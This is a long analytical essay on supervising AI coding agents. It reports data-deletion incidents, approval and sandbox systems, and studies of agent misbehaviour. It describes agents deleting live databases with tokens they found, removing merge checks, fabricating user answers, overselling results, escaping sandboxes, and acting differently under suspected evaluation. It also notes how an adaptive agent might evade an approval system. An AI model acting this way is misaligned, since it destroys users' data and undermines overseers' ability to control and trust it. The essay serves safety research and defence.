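According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the daily amount of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed.

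The amount of code overstates the amount of work, because agents can write more code than they need. The second formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was one-seventh as long as the first, although the agents had a head start from the results they were given. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, an eightfold increase in code came with only 30% more releases. Reviewers still have to read the unnecessary lines, because any of them can contain a flaw. The 90% figure also covers only who wrote the code, not how much of it engineers read or how closely they directed the agents.

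Ordinary Claude Code sessions have the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent writes an average of 2,400 words in response to each message, which takes about ten minutes to read. Users who send their next message within a minute or two can't have read it all.

Automated systems do most of the monitoring of AI agents inside Anthropic, which published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those went to a person.

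A person therefore reviewed about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The engineers who started the agents may have looked at many of the others. The 50 may have been the right ones to review, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many harmful actions both systems missed.

Evidence from public projects mostly concerns whether maintainers merge agents' pull requests, which is easier to count than whether they read them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues attributed about 4% of 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects to agents. The true share is probably higher, because they identified agents by signs such as branch names and signatures, and counted an agent's change as human if a developer had removed those signs.

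The average merge rate of 77% also depends heavily on OpenAI's Codex, which had the highest rate and opened nearly two-thirds of the agent pull requests. The other four agents together had a rate of about 55%. Merge rates stayed fairly stable as projects gained experience with agents, so maintainers showed little sign of becoming more trusting or more selective. They were generally more willing to merge narrow, clearly defined changes than changes that required a broad understanding of the project.

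A high merge rate can mean that the code was good or that nobody looked closely. Duma and colleagues found that 84% of agent pull requests had no human reviewer on record. Some people read changes without leaving a record, but a lack of close review is still a plausible explanation for high merge rates.

### The time nobody records

The software logs run time and approvals automatically, but unattended time is harder to measure because it depends on what a person is looking at, which usually isn't recorded. A developer who starts a 45-second turn on a Friday evening might not see the result until Monday.

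The existing studies also miss many of the sessions where agents are likely to work unattended the longest. Anthropic's follow-up study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". This includes agents that another program starts, often with nobody at the keyboard. When customers build agents through the public programming interface, Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it can't measure how long those agents worked or how long they went unobserved.

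Companies could measure unattended time directly by recording when an agent acts and when a person first opens the record of that action. Claude Code users' messages already allow a cruder estimate, based on the time between one message and the next. Unlike turn length, this would include the hours after the agent stops. It would overestimate unattended time for users who watch without typing, and underestimate it for those who type "carry on" without reading anything.

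The amount of unsupervised work also depends on the number of agents. If all 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run worked throughout, they did more than three years of agent work in 28.7 hours. If a person checked once a day, up to 24,000 hours of that work, or about 2.7 years, could have built up between checks.

Investigations of incidents such as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face can establish how long agents acted before anyone noticed. But they cover only the incidents that someone discovered, so they can't show how long agents typically work unattended.

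## What changes when no person is watching?

Whether an agent is misaligned or trying to help, leaving it alone lets small risks add up and early mistakes spread into later work, and it gives damage time to grow. No single action becomes riskier, unless the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each action an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and the actions are independent of each other. The chance of at least one harmful action in n actions is then:

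1 − 0.999ⁿ

The risk is about 39% over 500 actions and passes 50% just before the 700th. Claude Code averages about ten actions per user message, so 500 actions correspond to around 50 messages, or one long overnight job.

Checking each action lowers the risk only to the extent that the check catches harmful actions. If people caught them as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did, the 39% risk would fall only to 35%. Anthropic's classifier would lower it to about 5% if it caught harmful actions at the same rate as in that test.

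Real actions are neither independent nor equally risky. Reading a file rarely does harm, while an agent that has misunderstood its task may make several harmful changes in a row. Suppose only one session in ten is risky, and each action in it has a 1% chance of doing harm. The average risk per action is still 0.1%, but incidents are rarer and worse, because only about 10% of sessions include any harm and the risky ones include about five harmful actions each.

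The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate. In August, Anthropic's monitoring blocked about 0.002% of decisions by agents working inside the company. If all the blocked decisions would have been harmful and no others were, an unmonitored session of 500 actions would have about a 1% chance of causing harm. A company running a thousand such sessions a day could still expect harm in about ten of them.

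### How early mistakes spread

Most steps in a long task depend on earlier ones. The agent at the web shop might wrongly conclude that the database stores all times in London time. It then writes a conversion, adapts the invoices to it and adds tests that expect the converted times. A developer who saw the first step could have corrected the agent in one sentence. If she doesn't see the work until morning, she has to work out which changes depend on the mistake.

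If an agent is equally likely to make a faulty assumption at any point in a 500-step task and nobody checks its work until the end, it takes an average of 250 more steps after the error. Checking every 50 steps reduces that average to 25. An automated test can do this if it covers the faulty assumption and the agent can't rewrite the test.

*AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes how such errors become safety problems. An agent may rely on a permission that no longer applies, or forget to withdraw access it set up for a single step. When a summary replaces the record of a long session, the source of a claim can get lost, and the agent may then treat an unconfirmed statement as an approval. A reviewer who sees only the latest action can't spot these errors. Most earlier safety tests couldn't reveal them either, because their records averaged between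 1.5 and 7 tool calls, compared with 49 in the laboratory's new test.

Agents may also respond badly to their own mistakes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at the software and database hosting company Railway, argues in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. He gives no figures, and the security site The CyberSec Guru describes an exception, in which Claude Code noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the script it had started.

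### How damage grows

Some kinds of harm continue until somebody notices. Suppose the agent's invoice fix goes live at seven in the evening and charges the wrong tax. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour, it will have sent 560 wrong invoices by nine the next morning. A developer who checked the results after ten minutes would have had about seven to correct.

Late discovery can also leave nothing to restore from. If a company keeps daily backups for a week and finds corrupted data after ten days, every backup contains the corruption. On a single computer, a few minutes' delay can be enough. In the case The CyberSec Guru describes, the script ran in the background for four minutes, and by then the drive had physically erased the deleted data. Recovery software could still list the file names, but the files held only zeros.

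### Four stories about deleted data

AI agents have been blamed for deleting data in four widely reported cases. In two of them, Replit and PocketOS, the companies involved have confirmed that an agent was responsible.

| Incident | What was lost | What survived or came back | Evidence that an agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The user recovered the data | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
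| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and its ordinary backups | The hosting company recovered the data within about three days | The customer and the hosting company agree |
| A developer's Windows project, September 2026 | 48,218 files and the project's saved history | The history was unrecoverable | One person's Reddit post, since deleted |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | The finished edit of a television season | The raw footage | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster found human error and no AI |

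The Replit case is now mainly of historical interest. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent during a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database, then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier version. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data and developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

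PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, gives this account in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On a Friday afternoon, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login. It looked for another way in and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

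The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this. Crane and Railway still disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane maintains that Railway offered no way to limit the token's permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process made it easy to create one with full access.

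The September case is plausible but unverified. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, Claude Code was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to folders elsewhere. It treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The French site Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself. Both reports trace back to the same developer, whose post was deleted. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes that post.

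The television story probably isn't an AI accident. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources were anonymous (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had made the mistake and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The season had to move to 2027 while editors recut it.

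### Mistakes as evidence about misaligned agents

In every case involving an agent, the deletion looks like a mistake. Losing the data didn't help the agent with its task or with any other goal evident in the reports.

The agents' own explanations add little and shouldn't count as proof of innocence or guilt. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent what had happened, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. In November 2026, an agent that had deleted a law professor's lecture notes blamed its own "carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A model writes these explanations afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and may produce whatever fits the record.

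Besides misjudging a command, the PocketOS agent broke its instruction not to take destructive steps unless asked, and it used a key that nobody had given it for the task. This was at least careless overreach. It was misalignment in the strict sense only if the agent knew that Crane would object, and there isn't enough in the record to tell whether it did.

The accidents are good evidence that an agent needs access but not skill to destroy a company's data, and that a written rule doesn't physically stop it. This supports the junior-level argument's premises about permissions and checking. The accidents provide almost no evidence about whether agents have misaligned goals. They also can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without trouble.

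Accidents may also make recovery look easier than it would be after deliberate sabotage. Lemkin got his data back because he tried something the agent had told him wouldn't work. An agent that wanted the data to stay lost could make the same false statement on purpose. It could also start on a Friday evening, when nobody would be back for days.

### Watching isn't the same as being able to intervene

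A person at the keyboard could not have stopped the PocketOS deletion once it had begun. The database was gone in nine seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an unfamiliar command and work out what it does.

The same is true when a person makes the mistake. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a platform for software projects, was repairing a standby copy of a database and cleared a folder to try again. He had typed the command himself, was paying full attention, and noticed the problem within a second or two. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) recounts that GitLab still lost its live database and that several of its backup systems turned out to be unusable. GitLab recovered from a copy made six hours earlier for its test environment.

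To prevent harm, a person has to notice it, understand it and stop it before it becomes permanent. Watching helps only with noticing. The agent in the September case deleted an average of 468 files per second, so a developer who pressed the stop key after 20 seconds would have lost more than 9,000 files. Watching is much more useful against slower harm, such as the wrong invoices.

Approval beforehand is the only human check that could have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But the request identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so Crane would have had to recognise that it belonged to the live database. He would also have had to read the request carefully, which people stop doing after dozens of harmless ones. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a 2025 essay for Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he often didn't understand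 the commands Claude Code asked him to approve. The constant requests annoyed him, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

At Claude Code's typical pace, a person following every action live would have very roughly five seconds for each, so more diligent supervision wouldn't solve the problem.

The alternative is to delay harmful actions. Before the accident, a deletion through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now delays both by 48 hours, which gives people about 19,000 times as long to react as Crane had. Even this may not cover a weekend, since a developer who leaves at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday morning is away for 63 hours. A delay protects her only if it is longer than her absence or if the system alerts someone as soon as the deletion is scheduled.

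### Permissions and backups

Narrow permissions are the most basic protection, because they work whether or not anyone is watching and whatever the agent intends. A token that could only manage web addresses would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. Lee points out that narrow permissions suit agents better than people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, but a company can start a separate copy of an agent for each task and give it only the files the task requires.

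Useful work often requires dangerous access. In September 2026, Railway began offering all its customers sandboxes that a developer can give to an agent and later destroy. According to Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026), developers can also connect these sandboxes to existing services and databases. An agent in a connected sandbox can't damage the developer's own computer, but it may be able to damage the database. Abdelwahab recommends giving agents short-lived access to a fixed set of Railway's tools, and claims that it is then "not possible for an agent to go rogue". This set-up limits what an agent can do, but the claim goes too far because the agent may still misuse the tools it has.

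Permissions also have to account for credentials left where an agent can find them. PocketOS never intended its agent to have the token, but it was in a file the agent could read.

Backups that the agent can't reach limit the damage if permissions fail. Crane objected that Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but 30 hours after the accident Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible, so he wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they can restore lost data. The September developer apparently had no copy on another machine. Companies also need to practise restoring their data, because the backups at GitLab and the Swedish production company failed when they were needed.

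A backup restores only what existed when someone made it. If a company makes one backup a day and a deletion comes at a random time, it loses 12 hours of work on average.

### Asking only about commands that matter

People might read approval requests more carefully if they got fewer of them. In Anthropic's data from its public API, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask four times in a 500-action session instead of 500 times.

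Crane sensibly adds that the agent must not be able to give the approval itself, which Bashi AI's approval rule didn't guarantee. He suggests sending a text message or an email to a person.

The harness still has to identify which commands are consequential, and the text of a command is often not enough to do that. The same command to clean up and rebuild a project may delete only temporary files when run in one folder but all of the source code when run in another, because its effect depends on a script written by someone else. A reviewer, human or automated, can't distinguish the two cases from the command alone.

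### Running a command before approving it

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that deals with this by trying each command out. It works as follows:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the internet switched off, and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
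3. It condenses this record into a short report on the effects. In one of the tests, the reports were over 99% smaller than the raw records.
4. A separate model compares the report with what the user asked for, and approves or blocks the command.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result and shows the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

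The team tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in that version is always an error. All the systems in the table used the same model as the agent.

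| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (the agent reviews its changes afterwards) | 21.2% | 35.3% | |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison with auto mode isn't quite fair, because auto mode ran in Claude Code and Caper ran in a different harness. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, the harm rates were 10.0% and 6.9%. Caper's advantage shrinks on SABER but remains large when the harm isn't apparent from the command.

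Stricter judgement alone doesn't achieve this. Without the report on effects, the same approving model allowed harm in 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A developer would soon switch off a system that blocks most of her harmless commands. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9%, slightly below Caper's rate, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Compared with predicting the effects, observing them mainly helps the model let harmless commands through.

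The YoloFS results show the risk of relying on undo. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and leaves the agent to reverse them. The agent did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and the harm remained in 33 of the other 36. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no approval, partly because nobody can recall a password once it has been sent.

Caper reduces harm, but the agent finishes less work and runs more slowly. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any approval, and with Caper it declined or paused about twice as often. So where Caper prevented harm, the task often went unfinished. That is usually a good trade, but it matters to someone who expects a finished job in the morning. Caper takes a little under four seconds per approved command, or about half an hour over 500 commands. An approving model that reads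 only the text is almost as slow.

The results also depend on the approving model. With a weaker model, the report on effects cut wrongly blocked commands from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The stronger model let harm through in 1% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks when it was given only the command and the report, compared with 7.8% when its input also included the conversation. The difference is about seven tasks in a single round of tests, so it may partly be chance. A user's request may also make a harmful command look authorised.

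Caper would probably have caught the script in the September case, because the script affected only one computer. In the PocketOS case, switching off the internet would have made the request to Railway fail, and the report would have shown the attempt. But an agent that manages live systems needs such connections, and restoring a sandbox doesn't bring back a database on another company's server. For commands sent there, the other company has to provide the protection, as with Railway's 48-hour delay.

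Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test Caper against an adversary that adapts to it. Such an adversary might behave well during the trial run, delay the harm or spread it over several innocent-looking commands. The tests are therefore much better evidence about careless agents and booby-trapped tools than about a misaligned agent that knows how the system works.

### Whether ordinary workplace safeguards are enough

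Lee believes that companies already have most of what they need, because they have always employed people whose interests differ from their own. They limit each employee's access, have experienced colleagues review important changes, release new software to a few users first, and keep old versions so they can go back. He accepts that AI models can deceive people, but regards this as a familiar problem. He expects the people who sign off on high-stakes decisions to keep demanding proposals they can understand.

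Lee also rejects the argument that competition will force companies to give up human review. Banks and hospitals could already work much faster with less oversight, but they keep the oversight because a serious mistake would harm them more than the delay does. Many decisions also lead to slow physical work. If a factory takes years to build, another month of reviewing the plans hardly matters.

This argument is stronger for factories and hospitals than for ordinary software. An agent can change a web shop in seconds, and no regulator requires a review. Recorded human review, one of the safeguards Lee relies on, is also rare for agents' pull requests in public projects.

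Understanding AI published several readers' replies beneath the essay. One objected that sandboxes and human approval work only until an agent is capable enough to break out or to talk people into approving its plans. Another expected workers to defer to a system that their managers keep describing as superhuman. A third worried that agents only slightly better than human experts, but a hundred times faster and far cheaper, might produce more work than anyone could realistically check.

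In the same discussion, a defender of the essay pointed out that many software developers could bypass the restrictions at their own workplace, and companies manage despite this. But those developers, unlike agents, could lose their jobs for doing so. The objection about capability has also become less hypothetical since the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. A well-built sandbox is probably still a serious obstacle, though, for an agent with only junior-level ability.

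Lee answered the point about deference with the example of lawyers who filed AI-written documents without checking them. Some got into serious trouble, and the profession learned to check. The deletion accidents fit this account quite well, since in each confirmed case an ordinary safeguard was missing and the company responsible added it soon afterwards. But people learn this way only from failures they can see and survive. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, while a backdoor or a spoiled safety test may go unnoticed for years.

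Human approval may also become less effective as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 requests a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. She sees a harmful one about every 20 working days, often enough to stay alert. If a better agent makes only one harmful request in 100,000, she sees one about every eight years. The company is much safer from ordinary mistakes, but its reviewer has had almost no practice when a dangerous request arrives. A company could test for this by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests into the real ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

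## How often do coding agents act against their instructions?

The argument that junior-level ability is enough to raise safety concerns assumes that agents sometimes knowingly act against the wishes of the people they work for. In a public set of real coding sessions, agents seriously weakened the review of their own work in about one session in fifty, and gave seriously misleading reports of success about as often. In most of these cases, the agents seem to have been trying to finish the task, or to look as if they had, rather than pursuing a goal of their own.

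### What agents did in real sessions

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce released a study of about 8,600 coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Somewhat more than half came from SWE-chat, the public dataset of volunteers' sessions. The rest were Transluce's own. The study looked for two kinds of behaviour:

- Overselling means leading the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.
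- Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's informed permission.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, rated every transcript. For overselling, it listed the agent's statements to the user and compared them with the record of what the agent had done and seen. For monitor evasion, it identified the checks that applied to the work and assessed whether the agent had weakened any of them. Bypassing or weakening a check counted as evasion even if the agent openly admitted it or restored the check afterwards.

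The judge rated a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or the consequences were serious. An agent's behaviour was flagrant if, for example, it made a claim that it had called false in its reasoning. Serious consequences included unreviewed code going live. Honest mistakes didn't count as severe. Transluce then had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated in METR's tests, argue against each severe rating and decide whether to overturn it. People at Transluce read samples of the ratings and revised the judge's instructions.

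| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Most overselling was minor. One agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page behind the login screen. In a severe case, a user started a planning process that required the agent to ask for the user's preferences, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file whose contents other agents would treat as settled, and presented a summary of the decisions. The confused user then asked where the answers had come from.

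In a severe case of monitor evasion, an agent removed a project's two requirements for merging a change, an approval and a passing test run. It merged its unreviewed change and put the requirements back, and the project's software deployed the change automatically. The agent had told the user that it was merging, but not that it would remove the requirements first.

Agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient". One noted in its reasoning that the user had explicitly asked for a full review process, then skipped it because the fix was small. This agent knew what the user wanted and did something else, so it was misaligned in the strict sense, even though it was working on the user's task. Such cases support the argument's fourth premise better than the deletion accidents do, because the agent's reasoning shows that it was aware of the instruction it went against.

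### How far the figures apply elsewhere

The sessions aren't a random sample, and the difference between the two columns of severe cases shows how much this matters. A single SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. Without those 41 sessions, the rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. This user had written detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. But an agent can't evade a check in a session that has none, so the rate among sessions with checks must be higher than 1.9%.

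AI judges can also undercount or overcount violations. Transluce found that they had trouble noticing omissions, such as an agent declaring a pull request ready without having run a required review. They also couldn't see the whole codebase, and a case counted as severe only if the transcript alone proved it. But some users may have been happy with behavior the judge counted as evasion. When one agent repeatedly overrode a project's merge rules, for example, the user responded by asking for more changes.

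The study doesn't allow a fair comparison between models either. Opus 4.6 produced nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions that the judge rated for overselling. Opus 4.7 oversold its work half as often, in 8 of 46 sessions, but that sample is small, and developers may have given it different tasks.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used developers' complaints instead. It examined 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It calls all of these misalignment, though many were honest mistakes. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes (not of all sessions) and had misreported its own work in 23%.

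Complaints became less common over time, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Agents therefore seem to be improving faster at programming than at following rules and reporting honestly. In more than 90% of the episodes, the developer had to do extra work or lost trust in the agent, but there was no irreversible damage, although the AI judge that rated severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. Relying on complaints also misses any false report that the developer believed.

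### Giving every agent the same tasks

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real codebases. Unlike real sessions, it can give every agent the same work. In each task, the agent has to complete a function, delete or move something, or run or test existing code. The benchmark measures eleven kinds of misbehaviour, mostly by comparing the files afterwards with what they should contain. An AI judge handles four measures that depend on the record of the agent's actions.

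The team tested three harnesses with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen coding model, and tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent did | Type of task | Claude Code | Highest rate for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files nobody asked it to delete | Managing files | 12% | 24% |
| Changed a function's description when it only had to write the code | Writing code | 2% | 59% |
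| Made unnecessary changes to the computing environment | Running and testing code | 28% | 53% |
| Created files nobody asked for | Running and testing code | 79% | 79% |
| Didn't read the required files, or read others unnecessarily | Running and testing code | 73.5% | 98.5% |

Most of the behaviour was less serious than these rates make it sound. For example, leaving a test script behind counted as creating an unrequested file. The results are good evidence that agents often do more than they should on simple tasks, but poor evidence that they do so knowingly, because the benchmark doesn't measure intent. All the models tested date from 2025.

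The harness made a large difference. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the environment in 53% of the running and testing tasks in the OpenHands harness, but in only 11% in the smolagents harness. Adding written rules changed the average rate of misbehaviour very little, from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands.

Do and colleagues cut the averages sharply, to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands, by choosing a few rules and specialised tools for each task, such as a tool that can edit only one function. In OpenHands, agents could still use the general editing tools and sometimes did. A company that wants its agents to follow its rules should therefore restrict their tools as well as write instructions, as Bashi AI also learned.

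### Would an agent leave an unlocked sandbox?

Newer models do much better on at least one test of whether agents respect boundaries. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) describes the same improvement. The result also applies to some extent to the widely available Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.

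The test matters for the argument about junior-level ability because using a password that someone left exposed takes very little skill. The PocketOS agent used one before deleting the company's database. A weakened sandbox mainly tests whether an agent will cross a boundary, because doing so takes less skill than it would in a strong sandbox.

### Three explanations

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, proposes an explanation that fits much of this evidence. Greenblatt argues that agents seek apparent success, sometimes at the expense of doing the work well. He thinks the cause is training on work that is hard to grade. If a grader can't tell complete work from work that only looks complete, training rewards both.

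Greenblatt doesn't think these agents hold coherent hostile goals or sabotage work on purpose. He suspects that most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of learned habits, reinforced by rationalisation. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. But when he asks such an agent whether it has completed all its instructions, it typically admits at once that it hasn't.

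Greenblatt bases this mostly on his own experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he gives unusually hard tasks and long unsupervised runs. Transluce's study isn't fully independent support, because his writing inspired Transluce's choice of which behaviours to look for.

The same behaviour could also come from incompetence, or it could be an early sign of scheming, in which an agent hides its real goals and behaves well until misbehaving would serve them. The three explanations predict different behaviour on long tasks that are hard to check.

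| Explanation | What the agent does on such tasks | What it says if asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Makes more mistakes, and its reports are wrong in both directions | It doesn't know what went wrong |
| Seeking apparent success | Skips difficult parts, and its errors make the work look better | It often admits the problem |
| Early scheming | Mostly works well, with rare and well-hidden sabotage where this brings lasting influence | It denies the problem |

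Incompetence can explain most of what SWE-MISBEHAVIOR measured, but not why some agents noted a rule in their reasoning and then broke it. It would also be useful to compare how often agents understate and overstate the quality of their work. If they did both equally often, incompetence would look more likely. Transluce searched only for overstatements, so its figures don't allow this comparison.

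Another approach is to give the agent a way to know when it has failed. In one environment from *why do models task game*, an agent must make a dashboard load within 150 milliseconds without spoiling its appearance. It can run a script that checks both requirements, which the project's automatic tests don't cover. If the agent sees the script fail and still marks its pull request as ready, it must have known that the work didn't meet the requirements.

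The evidence for scheming is weaker. The agent that removed the merge requirements told the user it was merging, and it gained nothing lasting. Anthropic monitored its model Mythos 5.1 and found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). The misbehaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception. However, a model that was good at scheming would leave much the same record. Anthropic's alignment researchers have also built scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code. Anthropic calls these results early warning signs, not real-world incidents.

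A tendency to seek apparent success could also develop into scheming. Greenblatt points out that companies train models in ways that can reward cheating, then choose the models that behave best in use. This favours models that cheat in training but don't appear to cheat elsewhere. A schemer would behave this way, but so would other kinds of model.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. Much safety research involves such tasks, and having a second AI review the work may not help. He found that misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded AI reviewers that the work was good, occasionally even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for.

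### Agents that suspect a test

The drop from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test could mean that the newer model respects boundaries more or is better at recognising tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic's audit looked for an effect on what the model did, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness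 changed the model's behaviour.

An agent could therefore have a low rate in tests and a much higher one in real use. Suppose it leaves its sandbox in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate is 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If it never suspected a test in real use, the rate there would be 30%. The 2% and 30% are invented, and Mythos 5.2's rate in real use may be about 3%, but the test result alone can't show whether it is that low or much higher.

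Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. A model's written output may not reveal this awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

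Agents can also behave worse when they suspect a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's cyber tests. In one attack, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

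Some bad behaviour in tests might therefore disappear if the model knew that the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence, which is sensible because a model that mistakes reality for a test can do real harm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in this case because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

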